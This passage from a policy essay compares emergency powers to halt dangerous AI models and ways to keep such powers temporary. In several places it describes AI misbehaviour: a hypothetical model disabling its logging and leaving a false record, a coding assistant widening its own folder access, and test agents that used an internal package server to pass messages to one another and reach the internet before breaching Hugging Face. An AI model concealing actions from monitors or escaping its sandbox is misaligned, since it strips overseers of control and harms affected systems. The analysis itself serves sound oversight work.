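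The second ground partly makes up for a weakness of fixed compute thresholds, which cover fewer capable models as training methods improve. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. If a better method produced an equally capable model with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the panel could raise an alert and the Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk without changing the threshold. The developer would then have to wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and it would need new reasons. But the Commission could remove the designation even if the whole panel objected.

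The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, it may demand documents under Article 91. It may also test the model under Article 92 and appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to help. Under Article 93, it may then request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

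The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall, which are harsher measures, explicitly requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, that clause means the Commission could ask for a withdrawal before it had finished an evaluation, though a court would probably expect good evidence.

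A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The Act sets no timetable for moving from an alert to a withdrawal. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding. Developers normally have at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposes a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards, under a rule taken from EU product-safety law, but it would have to justify skipping the usual step. A developer could challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the measure would stay in force unless judges suspended it. The Act does not set an end date for a withdrawal.

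Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market, so they would take the model away from customers but might not stop its developer from training a successor or letting its own staff use the model. The Commission might be able to limit this internal activity by requesting that the developer reduce a systemic risk, if it could show that the activity was the source of the risk.

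The AI Office also has to find out that something has gone wrong. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to it, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has important limits. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason. The scientific panel could raise an alert about an unreported incident, but only if it learned of the incident from someone other than the developer.

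A regulator has already used an older European law to get an AI service blocked within a day. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Its reasons included the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making changes the authority had asked for. The regulator could answer a narrow legal question from public facts. It would be much harder to establish so quickly that a model is about to escape its developer's control.

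### Export controls as an emergency brake

In 2026, US government export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. These controls allow officials to act quickly and with little outside review, although Congress did not design them to deal with loss of control over AI.

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, before anyone sends specified goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Officials don't have to show that an accident has happened or is imminent.

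The department can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. It used this power in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from freely selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The requirement took effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new federal rule. The restriction stays in place if officials do nothing, because the exporter must wait for a licence. An expert veto would have the same default, but experts rather than officials would hold the power to consent.

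Officials may grant export licences for reasons that have little to do with risk. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By August the administration was willing to grant licences if Nvidia gave the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Technical advisory committees can advise the department on export controls, but it does not need their agreement to impose or drop a licence requirement.

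An export restriction need not have an end date, and a company has few ways to challenge one. It can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the restriction normally remains in force during the appeal. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies, although a company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution.

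The US government could use export controls as an emergency power to stop an AI developer from sending a model's weights to a data centre abroad, but American staff could keep using the model in California. In older advisory opinions, the Commerce Department generally treated letting a foreign customer run software on an American company's servers as a service, not an export. A rule against transferring weights therefore has a clearer legal basis than a rule against letting foreigners use a model over the internet.

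A restriction aimed at foreigners can also affect Americans. A developer that couldn't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones might have to suspend the service for everyone until it could. If many of its engineers were foreign nationals, it might also have to reorganise the teams that maintain the model, including those that work on its safeguards.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power aimed directly at dangerous AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise this power through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks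 and essential services.

The bill is not law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as still in committee in late August. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

A company would be covered only if it operated an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, made such technology available to others, and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Because of the revenue condition, a company that released its first such model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December would not be covered until January 2028. A laboratory that built a very capable model but sold nothing would not be covered at all.

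The Secretary could close these gaps, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. The same clause would let a Secretary narrow the definitions. Raising the revenue condition to $5 billion, for example, would exempt several developers. The bill lists factors to consider, including the cost to small businesses and the capabilities of the technology, but it does not require any expert to agree to the changes.

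Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. In writing these rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated responses. A company might first slow the model, reduce its computing power or disable one capability, and shut it down completely only if those steps failed. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting essential services.

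The government could issue an order once the Secretary had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from whatever is monitoring it or is meant to shut it down;
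- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes this as a power to act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The bill's text goes much further, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. Even there, the harm required is well below the threshold in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is especially broad. Suppose a coding assistant rewrites a settings file so that it can edit folders its user had closed to it. It has altered a restriction without permission, which the bill gives as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. The main constraint on the Secretary would then be that an order must be proportionate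 to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Shutting the model down for millions of people surely would not be proportionate, though suspending one account might be.

In another respect, the power is narrow, because it applies only after an incident has happened. Strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster would not be enough unless the model had also done one of the four things. All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and developers might look less hard for it if finding it could lead to a shutdown.

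The bill also leaves unclear whether its exclusion for testing covers the kind of case that has alarmed legislators most, a breach that begins during an evaluation. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) reports that the bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed such a breach, at Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The sponsors may not have had such a case in mind, since their text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. They could settle the question by adding that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

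Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. CISA's technical staff would presumably advise too, but the bill gives no expert body a vote or a right to be heard. It also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets and details of security flaws, but it might prevent outside scientists from checking the evidence behind an order.

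A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by inspection or other means, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order during its review, although appeals courts can usually suspend federal agencies' orders.

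A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $20 million about every three and a half hours, and its fines would take 75 days to reach 3% of its annual revenue, the maximum under the EU's rules. The largest developers would probably have more to fear from the bill's other remedy, court action by the Attorney General.

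An order under the bill would have no end date, and the Secretary would not have to lift it once the danger had passed or explain why it should continue. By contrast, the Director-General in MIRI's draft treaty could change a limit without asking anyone, but only for thirty days.

### California's recommendations

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). After hacking incidents in the summer of 2026, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told state agencies to study a similar idea, a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent organisations continually verifying that it worked. The agencies published their response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November.

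It recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, according to UA.News. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt. The Kill Switch Act allows this only if the model has already misbehaved in one of the listed ways. But "compelling" and "imminent" are strict standards, so officials with good reason to think a model would become uncontrollable within six months might have to rely on the state's ordinary rules instead.

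Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If a model was dangerous only because its agents could run programs on the internet, disabling the agents might be enough, and customers could still use the model to translate documents. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. After each order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance, a step the federal bill lacks.

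The developer would have to act first. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the state would step in only in exceptional cases, when a company could not or would not contain a grave danger itself. Letting the developer go first has an advantage, because its engineers know the system best, but it could waste time if the developer insisted that it had the problem under control. A statute could give the developer a fixed time to respond, perhaps two hours, and let officials skip the wait if the danger was too urgent.

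To make a shutdown possible, developers and the cloud companies that host their models would prepare procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would regularly test these containment procedures and check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. The Kill Switch Act's list of required capabilities mostly covers stopping a finished model from running, so explicitly including training fills a gap.

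California's rules would also cover a different set of companies from the federal bill. According to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), the nonprofit AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI, welcomed a recommendation that the rules cover any company that spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. A laboratory with no product on sale could therefore be covered in California but not by the federal bill.

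A separate recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to AI systems that do AI research, and would let the state cap that amount if the research posed a catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called this a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a more flexible power to cap both the development and the use of such systems. A cap could stay in place for years, so it would be closer to an ordinary restriction than to an emergency order. The legislature would have to decide who could raise it. If state officials could do so alone, a developer that wanted more automated research would need to persuade only them.

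Independent verification organisations have the largest role of any experts in the plan. They would assess models throughout development and give the state their full findings, so officials considering an order would have a source of evidence besides the developer. Their independence is not yet secure. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the recommendations, the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence. The recommendations also include having legislators consider whether officials should assign evaluators to companies. Bullock points out that the legislature would still have to decide who selects and pays the evaluators.

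Officials may also gain a shutdown power before the organisations meant to inform its use are certified. Newsom's September order gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. If the legislature created the power early in 2027, officials might have to use it for some months without a certified verifier to consult.

California has no such power yet. In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session, and after the recommendations appeared, AVERI urged him to call one. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals for emergency powers in California and Congress on 23 November, none of them enacted.

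In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in AI regulation, along with missing controls on training and internal use.

### How the four powers compare

| | EU AI Act | US export controls | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Introduced in July 2026, not law | Need legislation |
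| Trigger | A measure is necessary and appropriate; some measures need an evaluation first | National security or foreign policy | A listed incident has happened outside testing | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Role of experts | A panel can raise a formal alert, and its members can help evaluate the model | Committees may advise | None stated | Independent organisations test models and shutdown procedures, and report to the state |
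| Speed | No deadline; usually at least ten working days for comments | Can take effect on notice | Can take effect once the Secretary has consulted two other officials | Immediate, if the developer has failed to act |
| Appeal | EU courts, which can suspend the measure | Within the department, with very limited court review | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal court within 60 days | State courts, which could suspend the order |
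| End date | None | None required | None | None, but officials must lift the order when the imminent danger passes |

These differences matter in the earlier hypothetical case, in which an evaluator reports that the model a developer's staff use every day turned off its logging during a test and left a false record.

In Europe, the scientific panel could raise an alert that afternoon. The Commission might then spend weeks testing the model, and withdrawing it from the market might not stop the staff from using it. The US Commerce Department could act the same day, but only against foreign access. The Kill Switch Act lists hiding an action from a monitoring system, which is what the model did, but the Secretary could not issue an order because it happened in a test. If an engineer found one similar false record in the model's everyday work, the Secretary could act at once. California's officials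 would have to decide whether a single unconfirmed report was compelling evidence, and whether the developer was already dealing with the problem.

An expert body with a formal role could help most with that last judgement. Under the EU's rules, the panel can at least put its suspicion on record, so that the Commission has to decide whether to investigate. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary choose whether to ask for technical advice, and it might be that nobody outside the department would know what the advice was. Giving a panel like the EU's the right to send the Secretary a formal alert would not delay an order, because the Secretary could still act without one.

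Several governments could also restrict the same model at once. If the U.S. federal government and California each ordered a halt, the service could not resume until both lifted their orders, so each would in effect hold a veto over the model's return. That would make a mistaken release less likely, but the developer might have to satisfy two governments that had asked for different repairs.

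## How can an emergency power be kept from becoming permanent?

An emergency power is least likely to become permanent if every measure expires unless someone other than the official who ordered it votes to renew it. In the United States, the president renews emergencies alone, and some have lasted for decades. For AI, though, automatic expiry may put an unsafe model back into use. But if experts can veto the expiry, a thirty-day order could last as long as they object.

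### The fear of abuse

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued in October 2026 that the US government can already take an AI model off the market without showing that the company has crossed any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. Cato's example is the export controls the government imposed on a leading AI company earlier that year. Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably impose such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

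A power like this can do harm even if nobody uses it, because a company that fears losing its main product may agree to demands that have nothing to do with safety. Cato warns that a president could punish a developer whose model he considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach while preparing to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive business practice. Users could suffer too, because they write and argue with the help of these models, and the First Amendment protects much of what they do.

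A company may be able to turn to the courts even if the government gives no reasons, though Cato claims otherwise. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views the officials dislike. But a developer would have to prove the official's motive, and its model might be unavailable for months while it tried. A statute could reduce the risk of this kind of abuse by letting officials act on what a system does, such as evading its monitors, but not on the opinions in its output.

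In another October article, the Cato Institute discusses the emergency powers of state governors. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Public fear of AI could tempt governors to declare one. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity.

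Cato accepts that a real AI emergency could happen and proposes that legislatures limit emergency powers beforehand. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. An approved declaration would have a fixed duration, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

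According to Cato, none of this would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is true of the legislative vote, the fixed duration and the list of tools, but the technical finding could delay an order if the governor needed it first. A law could avoid the delay by letting an order take effect at once and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless the technical body confirmed that the triggering event had occurred.

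### Why American emergencies last for decades

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because it worried that emergency powers were continuing without review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. An emergency declaration must name the laws the president intends to use, and it ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency.

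Despite these limits, more than 40 emergencies are still in force, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. The oldest began in November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) still listed it in June 2026. Renewal takes little effort. The Congressional Record carried four renewals on 5 November 2026, a day when the House met for two minutes, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026).

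Ending an emergency against the president's wishes is much harder. Under the original Act, a simple majority in each chamber could do it. After the Supreme Court rejected legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* points out that Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to override that veto. If everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore keep an emergency going.

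A president can veto a congressional resolution to end an emergency. Manne and Weinberger's *Trust the Process* recounts how Congress tried to end the emergency that President Trump declared at the Mexican border in February 2019. The House voted 245–182 for the resolution and the Senate 59–41, but Trump vetoed it and neither chamber could override him. Congress has ended an emergency only once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. He had already planned to end it a month later.

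Even the duty to hold a vote has proved easy to evade. In February 2026 House leaders tried to block votes on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs until 31 July. Representative Thomas Massie complained that their resolution in effect declared that "a day is not a day", which would keep the legal deadline for a vote from arriving. The House rejected the plan 217–214 (Roll Call, *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs*, 2026). The next day it voted 219–211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but AP (2026) called this largely symbolic because the president could veto it.

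The Supreme Court did more than Congress to limit the tariffs. On 20 February it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs. The ruling supports Cato's proposal for a specific list of tools, since a court can enforce the list even when legislators can't end the emergency.

A long emergency isn't always an abuse. Most current ones support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups, and many would probably win a vote in Congress if they needed one. But a standing emergency can be used for purposes nobody had in mind when it began. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* notes that Biden used the COVID-19 emergency, which Trump had declared, to claim the power to forgive student loans. An old order against an AI developer could likewise become a bargaining tool for a later administration.

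Reformers want emergency declarations to lapse by default rather than continue. The Cato Institute has proposed that a president's declaration expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and that Congress vote on each yearly renewal. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) also calls for new limits, including short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Under the 20-day rule, the border emergency would have ended in March 2019, and House leaders would have gained nothing by preventing a vote.

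For an AI order, Congress would also have to exempt the approval vote from the Senate filibuster. Otherwise, 41 senators could put a dangerous model back into use by refusing to end debate.

### What the states changed after COVID-19

During the pandemic, several states found that their time limits on emergency powers were weaker than they looked. Michigan had a 1976 law that required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency past 28 days, and a 1945 law with no time limit. When legislators refused to extend the emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued it under the 1945 law. The Michigan Supreme Court struck that law down in October, but within days the state health department imposed similar rules on masks and gatherings under a public-health law.

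Similarly, if Congress refused to renew an order shutting down an AI model, the Commerce Department might restrict the model through export controls. A sunset therefore works only if it also stops other agencies from imposing much the same restriction on the same evidence.

Pennsylvania's governor used to be able to renew a state of emergency every 90 days without the legislature's approval. In May 2021, voters amended the state constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. An emergency over opioid addiction, declared in 2018, lapsed in August 2021 because legislators did not extend it, although overdoses were still killing about 5,000 Pennsylvanians a year. Supporters of the change could argue that a problem lasting three years calls for ordinary laws.

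Kentucky limited emergency orders to 30 days in 2021. Its part-time legislature wasn't sitting when the Delta variant spread that summer, so the governor had to call a special session in September to extend some of his measures. Cato's 14-day limit would be even harder for a part-time legislature to meet. Leaving recess days out of the count, as British law does for Treasury orders to the Bank of England, would let an order run for weeks without a vote. A law could instead recall the legislature automatically when an official issues an order.

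Cato describes these state reforms as reactive and unnecessarily partisan, because legislators were judging a particular governor's decisions when they wrote the new rules. Legislators who limit AI orders now don't know which party or company the limits will help.

### How the World Health Organization ends an emergency

Under the World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, an expert committee advises on whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, but the Director-General decides. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. Governments may ignore these recommendations.

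In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the committee about mpox, then called monkeypox. By then, countries had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths since the start of the year (WHO, 2022). Members who favoured a declaration said that cases were rising and that nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. Opponents said that the disease was usually mild, that cases were levelling off in some countries, and that a declaration could increase the stigma against gay men.

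WHO Director-General Tedros said that nine committee members opposed declaring monkeypox an international emergency and six supported it, according to Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency* (2022). He declared the emergency anyway on 23 July. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022) reports that this was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement.

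If the experts had held a veto over tightening, they would have blocked the declaration. New cases began to fall within weeks, but vaccination and changes in behaviour were already under way, so the fall doesn't prove Tedros right. His decision was easier to defend because the recommendations weren't binding, so a mistake would have done little harm. An order to shut down an AI model, by contrast, could immediately cause large losses for its developer and customers.

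The recommendations also expire after three months, though the Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time. Tedros ended the first mpox emergency in May 2023. According to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*, he declared another in August 2024, updated its recommendations three times, and ended it in September 2025. Because the recommendations kept expiring, he had to review the evidence every few months, but he was still reviewing his own decision.

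To prevent endless renewals, WHO's temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after an emergency is declared. WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014, so its polio recommendations should have ended by 2016. It was still extending them in 2025, and no court or legislature could stop it. Few people object to fighting polio, but an AI developer under an emergency order would need someone able to enforce the limit.

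### Larger majorities for each renewal

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes making an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. In a chamber of 100 members, 21 opponents could therefore end the emergency after about six and a half months by voting against renewal.

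Ackerman thought governments panic after an attack and keep emergency powers long after the panic fades. His rule gives the opposition more control as time passes and pushes the government towards ordinary laws. If 55% of legislators still want a restriction after five months, they can't renew the emergency, but they can pass a statute. In the US Senate, the rule would make less difference at first, because most bills already need 60 votes to end debate.

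The rule suits a broad measure, such as a halt to all large training runs. It is harder to justify for an order against one defective model, because a model that hides its actions from monitors is as dangerous in the seventh month as in the first. A small group of legislators sympathetic to the developer could release the model from the order, even if the experts all believed the problem remained.

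Governments may also avoid the rule by using a different law. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rule, under which a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days without parliament's approval and every extension after the first needs a 60% vote. For COVID-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it by a month at a time. It lasted from March 2020 until April 2022.

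### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

In 2019, American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with no end date, and the grounding still ended. A MAX had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software meant to help control the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

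A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after that, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis to ground it. On 13 March President Trump announced that American MAX aircraft would stop flying. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, issued the order that day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

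The order stayed in force until the FAA withdrew it, so Boeing had to show it had fixed the problem. The new software had to compare two sensors, push the nose down only once for each false alarm, and never overpower the pilots. The FAA's pilots tested it in flight in mid-2020, and the agency published its proposed requirements for public comment. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union helped evaluate the new pilot training.

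Boeing pressed for a quick return. In December 2019 the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, told the company's chief executive that its timetable was unrealistic. He lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before using a MAX again, airlines still had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, retrain pilots in simulators and fly the aircraft without passengers. Europe made its own decision in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023.

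The stop probably stayed temporary because the regulators had identified a specific defect and Boeing could demonstrate a repair. An AI order could likewise name the behaviour that prompted it and the evidence needed to lift it. If a model had switched off its logging, for example, the developer might have to move the logging to a separate system that the model could not reach. Outside testers could check this without working out what the model intended.

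The case also shows that fixing one defect can leave others undetected. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault that the earlier review had not been designed to find. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and began returning them to service less than three weeks later, after approving an inspection method. Regulators may also have to rely on a company that has misled them. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the original software.

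### Should an order lapse if the experts object?

The expiry of an emergency AI order brings the emergency power into conflict with the expert veto. In the earlier hypothetical, a thirty-day order stopped a developer's staff from using a model that had switched off its logging. If renewal requires everyone's agreement, one objector can end the order, as either government could under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If the law treats expiry as loosening a restriction, the experts must consent to it, and the order continues for as long as they refuse.

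Letting experts veto the lapse of an emergency restriction would give them more power than an expert veto is meant to. Under a rule that lets two of five experts block a request, one official and two experts could together create a lasting restriction that no legislature had approved. The veto would also make the developer show that the model was safe, which current tests rarely allow, whereas Cato wants the government to have to show again that it was dangerous.

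Under a third rule, the order would lapse unless a majority of the experts extended it by finding that the danger continued. The table compares the three rules on the earlier assumption that each expert recognises a dangerous system with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.2. The further assumptions are that each government judges as accurately as one expert and that everyone judges independently.

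| Default on day 30 | Dangerous systems still stopped | Safe systems still stopped | Who mainly bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lapses unless both governments renew it | 49% | 4% | The public, if a dangerous model returns |
| The order stays unless the experts consent to its lapse; two of five can refuse | 96.9% | 26.3% | The developer and its customers, if a safe model stays off |
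| The order lapses unless three of five experts find that the danger continues | 83.7% | 5.8% | The public if the experts miss the danger or run out of time; the developer if they see one that isn't there |

The best rule for extending an emergency order depends on how often such orders are justified. If half are, letting two experts keep an order in force is better than requiring a majority finding, provided that wrongly releasing a dangerous system does more than about one and a half times the harm of wrongly holding back a safe one. If only one order in ten is justified, wrongful release must do more than about 14 times the harm, as in the earlier voting example. Officials who issue orders carelessly therefore weaken the case for letting experts prolong them.

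A rule that looks safe on day 30 can also fail if renewals are frequent. If the experts voted afresh every month, a dangerous system would still be off after three votes 59% of the time under the majority rule, and 91% of the time if two experts could block its return. The law could reduce this problem by making the first renewal longer, or by letting an earlier finding stand until someone produced new evidence. But if two experts could block the system's return and would object whatever the evidence, the order would never end.

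The default could also depend on what the order prevents. If an order suspending a hosted model lapses too soon, officials can issue another when new evidence appears, though the model may do harm in the meantime. If an order forbids a developer to publish a model's weights, the developer could publish them during even a one-day lapse, and a new order might then be useless. The first kind of order could reasonably lapse unless the experts voted to extend it, while the second could stay in force until the experts agreed to end it or the legislature lifted it.

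Either kind of order should still have an outer limit. For example, the experts could extend an order by 90 days beyond the original 30, which would give the legislature four months to decide whether to turn it into an ordinary restriction. If it did, the expert veto would protect that restriction like any other. If it did nothing, the model would return on day 121, even if the experts still considered it dangerous. The law could keep the model off until the legislature voted, but then legislators could make the order permanent by never holding the vote.

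The experts should also be able to end an order early. In the invented case, the developer repaired its logging after two weeks and satisfied the technical body, but the order still had 16 days to run. Experts who confirmed the original danger might be reluctant to admit a mistake, so the law could assign the decision to members who took no part in the first finding.

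## Would an emergency order stop a dangerous system in time?

An emergency order would probably come too late to stop an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, unless the developer had already reported the warning signs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over three days, and nobody linked the attack to OpenAI until a week after it ended. But OpenAI's staff had seen related activity two weeks before the attack began, when an order could still have prevented it.

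### Noticing, reporting, deciding and carrying out

Before an order can stop a system, someone has to notice that something is wrong and report it, the authority has to decide to act, and the developer has to carry out the order. Each step adds delay, so being able to decide in an hour helps little if the report arrives two weeks late.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses similar stages: detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It finds weaknesses in all of them. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. Detection depends mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Companies' safety frameworks differ in how they handle escalation,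 and there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. A year later, after the breach, OpenAI was still working out which behaviour should trigger escalation and who could decide to pause an activity.

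The time available for an emergency order depends on how control is lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that it will happen gradually in most cases, which would leave time to act on early signs. The Hugging Face breach partly fits that description. It followed weeks of smaller violations, but moved very quickly once it began.

### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

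The breach began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents learned to use that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

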